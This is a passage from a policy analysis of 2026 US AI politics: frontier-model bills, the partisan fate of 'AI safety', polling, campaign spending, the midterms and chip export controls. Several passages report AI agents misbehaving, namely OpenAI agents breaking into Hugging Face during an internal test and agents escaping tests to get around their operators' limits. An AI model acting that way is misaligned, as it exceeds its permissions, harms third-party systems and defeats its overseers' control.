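The duties on developers went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Trahan and her Republican cosponsor, Obernolte, introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's 2023 order.

Under the bill, companies would publish information about their models, write risk plans, report safety incidents and submit to outside verification. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would be stronger than any in the 2023 order or the 2026 access framework. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, would like the government to be able to make companies fix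 problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that by August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was asking for a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems. He made his proposal after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Obernolte hoped only for a hearing in November.

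The midterms changed the bargain over the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She has not yet published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build better AI systems.

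### Mandatory review and shutdown powers

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would go further than Trump's voluntary framework. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release and again after substantial changes. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to check for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

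This is close to a licensing system, although the deadline limits how long officials could delay a release by doing nothing. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the NSA would carry out the reviews, so the bill could make government testing compulsory while leaving Commerce's own testing center with a smaller role.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Fathom prefers competing private verifiers, licensed by the government, because they could improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. The NSA has access to secrets that a private auditor would need to judge some weapons risks. But customers and the public would learn little from a classified review, which is already a problem with the 2026 framework.

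A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the main role to the Department of Homeland Security. The bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after serious incidents. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

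| Bill | Main effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Puts the center into law | Approved by the Science Committee, 29 to 0; awaiting a floor vote |
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | Puts the research resource into law | Approved by the Science Committee, 29 to 0; awaiting a floor vote |
| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including a statute for the center | No committee vote |
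| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Requires risk plans, incident reports and outside verification | In the Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Allows emergency shutdowns | In the Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | Makes NSA review mandatory | In the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |

### How broad the coalition is

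Support for writing the center into law is broad, as it was in 2024. The important change is that Republicans can now present the office as their own and vote to keep it without defending Biden, because Trump's administration renamed it and gave it much of the security work in his Action Plan. That change took time, but it resulted as much from the change of president and new AI models as from patient negotiation.

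The coalition for binding rules is newer and less settled. The last three bills in the table all have sponsors from both parties, and in November House members started a bipartisan AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. But the bills differ on whether private verifiers, Homeland Security or the NSA should do the checking. A sponsor who supports one of these options may oppose the others, and several committees would have to give up some authority.

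The slower route has also not yet produced a law. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. At the conference where Obernolte complained of the slow pace, one of those Democrats, Sam Liccardo of California, said he hadn't seen "a serious AI bill" reach the floor.

### Whether preemption endangers the center

Rep. Ted Lieu's position is the clearest evidence that tying the center to preemption loses votes. He and the other leaders of a Democratic commission on AI said that the Great American AI Act "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Yet the American Leadership in AI Act, his bill with Obernolte, begins with a section putting the same center into law, according to the text published by Lieu's office. Lieu evidently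 doesn't object to codification or to working with Obernolte, but he has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling on what states can do.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped organize the 2024 letter, also opposed the draft's preemption, which Carson called "a generational mistake". Three weeks later his group celebrated the committee's vote for the separate research resource bill, which the group had endorsed (MacKenzie, in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*). Labor unions and 203 state lawmakers also objected to the freeze on state laws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Republicans thought the draft's regulation could undermine innovation.

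There is still a case for a package, because leaders have limited floor time and a $20 million testing office may never seem urgent enough to get any of it. Preemption gives technology companies a reason to lobby for the whole bill, and the safety duties give Democrats something in return for accepting it. The stand-alone bill has avoided most of the controversy but still hasn't reached the floor.

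But the package looks riskier for the center after the election than it did in June. Democrats can expect better terms if they wait until January, and Trahan's new version removes much of what industry wanted. Trump, whose administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, would have to sign the package or have his veto overridden. A modest bill that codifies the center and leaves state law alone would require much smaller concessions from either party. Combining the bills again in December would give the center's supporters a reason to vote no, as Cruz's amendment did in 2024.

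## How far AI safety became a partisan issue

Senator Ted Cruz's amendment to the 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute targeted efforts against disparate impact but not the testing of dangerous models. Partisan coding, in which an issue becomes associated with one party and the other opposes it for that reason, often affects only some parts of a policy in this way. A politician may dislike the words "AI safety", or distrust the organizations and donors who use them, and still want the government to find out whether a model can help build a weapon, break into a network or escape its operators' control.

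Between 2023 and 2026, Republican Party leaders turned against the language of AI safety and many of the organizations associated with it, but they kept most of the AI testing. Republican voters only partly adopted their leaders' views.

### How the term became a target

In May 2023, senators from both parties liked the idea of a federal AI agency. Trump had issued orders in his first term that, according to MeriTalk, set guidelines for the safe and trustworthy use of AI in government.

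Investors objected before most Republican politicians did. On 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his order, Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto that listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of technology's enemies. He had argued that summer that large AI companies wanted regulation to keep out smaller competitors, the kind of company his firm invests in.

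Trump took up the issue at a rally in Iowa in December, promising to cancel Biden's order on his first day and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 combined his complaint with the investors', blaming the order for both imposing left-wing ideas and hindering innovation. It promised AI development based on free speech, but its passage on AI does not mention tests for biological weapons or hacking. That month, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump and gave AI policy as one of their reasons.

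In November 2024, Cruz extended the attack to organizations with a letter to the attorney general suggesting that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, had tried to influence American policy without registering as a foreign agent. Three months later in Paris, Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that established companies ask for safety rules that suit themselves, as Andreessen had argued in 2023. NIST then removed AI safety from its consortium's agreements, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department removed it from the institute's name.

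Other terms in the dispute came from David Sacks, a venture investor who had become the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In August 2025 he said that the "doomer" predictions had proved wrong, using a dismissive name for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In October he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

During the same months, the administration was asking the renamed institute to test whether models could help with weapons and hacking. Republicans accepted concern about these risks because it fit an older concern with national security. Loss of control was slower to gain acceptance. Lutnick's list of "demonstrable" risks in June 2025 left it out, and so did the June 2026 order on access to frontier models. It returned only in October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests, when the institute's successor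 published practices on agents that get around their operators' limits. A few weeks earlier, Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

Republicans could easily associate Anthropic with the Democrats. It had supported regulation, and after Biden left office it hired several of his officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute.

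The dispute became serious in February 2026, over a military contract. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits. People disputed how firm those limits were, but the difference in how the administration treated the two companies suggests it objected to Anthropic, and to a supplier dictating terms, more than to the limits.

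The dispute then spread to matters that had little to do with the military. It was probably why Collin Burns lost the directorship of the testing center in April. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, some observers suspected a political motive.

Yet the June controls are poor evidence that the administration was hostile to safety itself. It had mocked doomers, but it restricted a model because it thought the model was too dangerous for foreigners to use. Anthropic defended itself by citing the government's testers. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the company's statement that researchers from the center had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That was Anthropic's account of their opinion, and the center published no report of its own.

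### Whether equity made safety an easy target

Biden's order covered safety, civil rights, workers' interests and privacy in one document. One criticism of the order is that this exposed the safety provisions to attacks aimed at its other parts. The platform's complaint about left-wing ideas and Cruz's amendment both fit this account. So does the AI Action Plan, which kept NIST's risk framework but objected to its mentions of diversity.

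Trump left more than half of Biden's executive orders in place on 20 January 2025, so the usual explanation for the AI order's repeal, that he cancelled Biden's orders whatever they said, is overstated. Biden had signed 162 executive orders. Trump's list that day had 78 items, including the AI order, and some of them were memoranda. He kept the order on AI data centers, which, as MeriTalk reported at the time, told two departments to lease federal land to companies that would build there and draw power from new clean energy sources. Trump disliked clean energy at least as much as equity, but he wanted the data centers, and the order lasted six months.

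That comparison isn't perfect either, because Trump had spent a year promising to cancel the 2023 order, while the data center order came too late for anyone to campaign against it.

A stronger objection to the criticism is that an order about safety alone would still have contained what investors disliked most. They complained about burdens on developers, and the duty to report on large models had no civil rights content. A narrower order would also have had fewer defenders, because civil rights groups and unions cared about the sections it would have left out. Including equity probably gave the campaign a better slogan, but the reporting duty probably would have been lost anyway.

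### What voters thought

The public never divided over AI as sharply as politicians did. In April 2023, Fox News' *Regulate AI?* reported that large majorities of both parties thought federal regulation was at least somewhat important, though it already described the difference between them as noticeable. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that the parties had converged. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were concerned, but Republicans' concern then fell while Democrats' rose.

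Three polls from 2026 give a more mixed picture. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked largely the same people twice, four months apart, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) asked whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago.

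| Date | Poll and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Fox News, 1,004 registered voters | Federal regulation of AI is very or somewhat important | 82% | 71% | 11 |
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,330 adults | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
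| May 2026 | Fox News, 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 adults | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC, US adults | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The gaps don't form a trend, because almost every row reports a different question. With perhaps 400 members of each party in a sample of 1,000, a six-point gap is barely distinguishable from none, though the 22-point gap is certainly real. Still, 58 percent of Republicans said in the summer of 2026 that a government run by their own party had done too little, and only 9 percent said it had done too much.

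Part of the larger gap probably reflects people's opinions of whoever is in office. In April 2023, with Biden as president, 50 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans had at least some confidence that the government could regulate AI properly. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew found that Republicans trusted the country's ability to regulate AI effectively more than Democrats did, with 54 percent of Republicans expressing at least some trust. The two questions differ, but the change of president very likely contributed to the reversal. Democrats who say the government has done too little may mostly be criticizing Trump.

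The parties disagree more about competition with China than about the risks of AI. Balara (2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters, including majorities in every group, preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. But Politico presented the downside of caution more directly in a September 2026 poll. Goddard (2026) reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead. The parties were similarly divided over working with other countries in the May 2026 Fox poll, with 6 in 10 Democrats in favor and 6 in 10 Republicans opposed.

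Neither party had clearly won the issue before the midterms.

- In early March 2026, NBC News found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately, according to The Washington Times (2026). It had surveyed 1,000 registered voters.
- In April, Fox News (2026) found 51 percent of 1,001 registered voters choosing the Democrats as better on AI and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.
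- In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll had the Republicans ahead by 42 to 40, also within the margin. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, points out that it was the only issue in the poll on which they led.
- A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage.
- In October, about 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side was better.

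These polls, taken within a few weeks of each other, probably disagree this much because many people haven't formed an opinion. Views of the president were clearer, with 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproving of his handling of AI.

### Republicans who wanted oversight

Some Republicans wanted oversight from the beginning. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican at the May 2023 Senate hearing, which Richard Blumenthal chaired. That September the two proposed licenses for advanced models. Three years later Hawley opened an investigation into the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. According to Crowell & Moring, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also sponsored a bill that would let people sue the companies behind AI agents over hacking. Budd, the North Carolina senator who defended the testing center in June, did not use the phrase "AI safety"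 in his letter.

In mid-September 2026, ten House members, including Republicans Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, asked both parties' leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop quotes their warning that the country can't rely on "clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting". Republican leaders had just taken the opposite position. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had told CNN that Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the people building the technology. Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The three Republicans still signed the letter in an election year, though it criticized companies and not the president.

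On 19 November, after the election, three House members started the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists its plans, which include endorsing bipartisan bills and quickly arranging briefings for members when an AI system causes an incident. One co-chair, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is a Republican, as are seven of the 26 founding members. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls that number notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. But even counting Moran, the caucus's eight Republicans are fewer than one in 25 House Republicans, and three of the eight come from Utah.

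In June, Obernolte still avoided the word "safety" in his bill on the testing center. Five months later he joined a caucus whose name begins with "AI Safety". The word may have regained its ordinary meaning after a summer of escaped agents.

Proposals near the middle, such as the FRONTIER Act, which has 11 cosponsors from both parties, are bipartisan, but the most restrictive ones are not. Crowell & Moring lists a bill from the independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. It also lists a similar plan from Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's Democratic senator-elect. If the public mainly associates AI oversight with such proposals, Republicans will find it easier to describe all oversight as a left-wing project.

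### The rival campaign funds

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the midterms, and neither belongs to a party. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal rules. It has one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans, and its two leaders come from opposite parties. Public First wants stricter rules. Brad Carson, the former Obama official, founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah.

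| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent funders | Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised before the general election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

The amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending and results from NDTV Profit. Leading the Future's better results are weak evidence of voters' opinions, since many of its candidates held safe seats and had hardly any record on AI.

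Leading the Future's best-known success came in a Democratic primary. In June it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. At that point the three candidates Leading the Future had helped most were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. One of them, Ritchie Torres of New York, is now a founding member of the safety caucus, as is Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported.

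The victory over Bores also cost the network future donations. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and in October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he wouldn't give again. According to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept's explanation is that the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular data centers and AI had become.

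The donors' other gifts leaned further toward Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. Anthropic's money works in the opposite direction. Carson's fund supports Republicans too, but a Republican who distrusts Anthropic can now describe the whole campaign for oversight as something the company paid for. That would be unfair to Hawley and Budd, whose positions don't depend on Anthropic's money, but it would still be effective in a primary.

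### The midterms

On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Other accounts describe the question as covering AI and data centers together. Either way, the answers don't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those who fear that AI will escape human control, and neither group was necessarily voting for model testing. On a broader question in the same poll, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good.

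CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most people who opposed a local data center voted Democratic. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because NBC put the opposition at 76 percent, and almost any opinion that three-quarters of voters hold will be common among the winners' supporters. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their own area but still voted for Republican candidates.

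Local ballot results show the same pattern. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 measures to restrict data centers in 10 states, more than half of them in Ohio. Voters sided against the industry on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota. Other organizations' counts differ slightly.

It is harder to say how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. CBS News (2026), which interviewed thousands of voters, called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and found that the economy drove much of the swing. Data centers had likewise ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy in a pre-election poll in Wisconsin. An investment strategist told Reuters that the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but interviews with voters are better evidence than a strategist's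 impression. AI probably made some difference in races where a candidate built a campaign around data centers, as Sherrod Brown did in winning his Senate seat in Ohio.

Republicans who turned against data centers late got no apparent benefit from it. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centers, but his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and beat him. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also changed his position and lost his race for the Senate. It was such a bad year for Republicans that both might have lost whatever they said about data centers.

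### Whether oversight will now belong to the Democrats

AI safety became a partisan issue between 2023 and 2025 mostly because of Republican leaders, their advisers and a small group of investors. Most Republican voters wanted more regulation throughout, although they were less alarmed than Democrats by 2026 and more worried about losing to China. The partisanship has faded in Congress, where a few Republicans now use the word "safety" themselves, but much less at the White House, which opposes most regulation while running its own testing program.

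AI oversight is more likely to become seen as a Democratic cause than it was a year ago. Miller and colleagues describe Democrats winning across the country by campaigning against the technology industry. Casar, who chairs the House progressives, called the result an early tremor of an "AI earthquake" and said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". That language is about wealth and corporate power, which divide the parties far more than hacking tests do. Linking safety to those issues could repeat what happened when Biden's order linked it to equity.

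The Senate's rules give Democrats a reason to keep AI safety bipartisan. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 Senate votes, and Democrats will be four short of that. They would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members to override a veto, even if no Democrat defected. A Democrat who wants a law therefore has to keep Republicans like Obernolte and Moran involved, though one who mainly wants a campaign issue for 2028 might prefer a bill that Trump vetoes.

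The party hasn't settled which of these it wants. According to Lau and colleagues, Hakeem Jeffries, the next speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept the Democratic leadership on 1 December, defeating a rival who had backed a joint committee on AI. Lori Trahan may face the first real choice, which is whether to advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. The House could then pass stronger rules sooner, but the bill would lose the Republican who has done most to make federal AI legislation respectable in his party.

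## Chip export controls of 2022 and the diffusion rule of 2025

Keeping advanced chips away from China has had steadier support in both parties than any other part of federal AI policy. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips that companies use to train AI models, and that framework is still in force. In January 2025 the department issued the much broader AI diffusion rule, which set limits for most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it four months later.

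The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued both rules during the Biden administration, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Their legal form therefore can't explain why only one lasted.

### The controls of October 2022

Export controls had a weaker legal basis before 2018. The previous statute lapsed in 2001, and for 17 years presidents kept the controls in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency. Congress attached the new act to the annual defense bill, which Trump signed in August 2018. The act has no expiry date. It lets the president require a license to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, and leaves most details, including which goods and countries to cover, to the executive branch.

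The parties had also agreed about China for years. Trump's first administration cut the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC off from much American technology, and Biden kept those restrictions.

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The second limit mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. BIS would normally refuse the license. The requirement also covered chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's, which are made mostly in Taiwan. BIS also restricted the sale of machines for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips.

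BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comment, and parts of it took effect the same day. BIS therefore moved quickly on the rule, even though the statute and the agreement on China had taken years.

Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test, so that computing power alone could bring a chip under the controls. BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

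| Nvidia chip | TPP | Compared with the 2023 limit of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| H20, designed for China after the 2023 change | about 2,370 | half |
| H100 and H200 | about 15,830 | 3.3 times |

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

BIS announced the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, with new exceptions. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Australia, were exempt from the limits, and adversaries such as China and Russia had no access. About 120 countries in between got quotas.

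The basic quota for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. Small orders didn't count toward it. Cloud companies that met security standards could get a general authorization to build data centers in these countries, but an American company could put no more than 7 percent of its computing capacity in any one of them. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models that developers keep private.

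The quotas were meant to stop China from getting chips through other countries and to keep the largest AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia attacked the rule immediately. The middle tier included Poland, Israel and Switzerland, and the European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members worse than others.

The rule took effect on publication, but BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May, two days before that deadline, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's updated client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, where Nvidia announced a sale of thousands of its newest chips to a state-owned company. The replacement took 18 months. Until then, the diffusion rule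 remained in the regulations with no effect. Some parts of it restated older guidance, and companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied.

### Why only one of them lasted

| | Controls of October 2022 | Diffusion rule of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act | Export Control Reform Act |
| Public comment | After the rule was in force | After publication, before most compliance dates |
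| Main target | China | Most countries, including friendly ones |
| Age when Trump returned | 27 months | One week |
| Result | Kept and extended, but loosened through licenses | Never enforced |

BIS issued both rules without first taking public comment, and it had discussed country limits for months before issuing the diffusion rule, so drafting speed doesn't distinguish the two. The diffusion rule was more late than hasty, and its timing certainly hurt it, because no company had yet reorganized its business around the quotas and nobody had an investment to protect. By January 2025, exporters had complied with the China controls for more than two years, and Japan and the Netherlands had adopted similar limits on chipmaking machines.

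But an earlier start probably wouldn't have saved the diffusion rule. Trump wanted to sell American chips to the Gulf states and other middle-tier countries, and the rule's quotas limited those sales. The 2022 controls served an aim he had pursued in his first term. They also had committed Republican defenders in Congress, while several Republican senators had asked the administration to withdraw the diffusion rule.

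### Loosening the controls by license

The act that lets officials require a license also lets them grant one. The Trump administration used that discretion to loosen the China controls without repealing them. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July. In August, Trump said the government would take 15 percent of the revenue.

In December 2025 he agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25 percent share. The 2018 act forbids fees for export license applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration planned to collect its share of H200 sales as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States for inspection. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reported that the conditions, which Commerce formalized in January, included a third-party review and a limit tied to Nvidia's sales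 to American customers.

By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues summarize. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The total is more than 17 times the number of H100s that the diffusion rule's basic quota would have allowed Poland over three years, although some of the approved chips may have been less powerful than the H100.

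None of these chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In August it put its revenue from Chinese data centers at near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chinese government had been discouraging purchases to help its own chipmakers, which is probably part of the reason. Commerce had formally removed much of the barrier, but the shipments critics feared had not followed by the spring.

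Like the older laws behind Biden's 2023 order, the 2018 act let the president restrict chip exports but didn't require him to. The coalition on China did more to limit him. It didn't stop the H200 decision, but it helps explain why the administration attached conditions and left the license requirement in place. The framework still existed in law after 2025, but how it worked depended on what Trump wanted from China and Nvidia at the time.

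### The Nvidia affair

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping China get restricted chips. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her and resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 1 December Jensen Huang testified that he had never believed the allegation about her, but he conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

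The details that emerged about enforcement matter more for the controls than the affair itself. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, about the H200 conditions. Commerce showed Nvidia its draft, Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and the official in charge of export controls asked Teter to present the Chinese companies' views to American agencies.

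The summary of Teter's testimony comes from a House committee whose chairman wants tighter controls, and it is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Still, if the summary is accurate, companies that the conditions were meant to restrain had a chance to comment on them before Congress did.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centers there began serving Chinese customers.

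BIS filed an interim rule targeting this business on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

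The rule also formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. But it requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions. Although the quotas are gone, the administration has returned to one of the arguments for them, that controls on China fail if chips can reach Chinese companies through friendly countries.

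The rental limits have a legal weakness similar to that of the June letter on Anthropic's models, because BIS had earlier advised that remote access isn't an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had even supported a bill to give it power over rented computing. BIS now claims that the ban has existed since 2023. BIS (2026) also said, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

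### The defense bill

Several members of Congress want to write tighter controls into the fiscal 2027 defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China; a revised version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced ones, and remote access to them |
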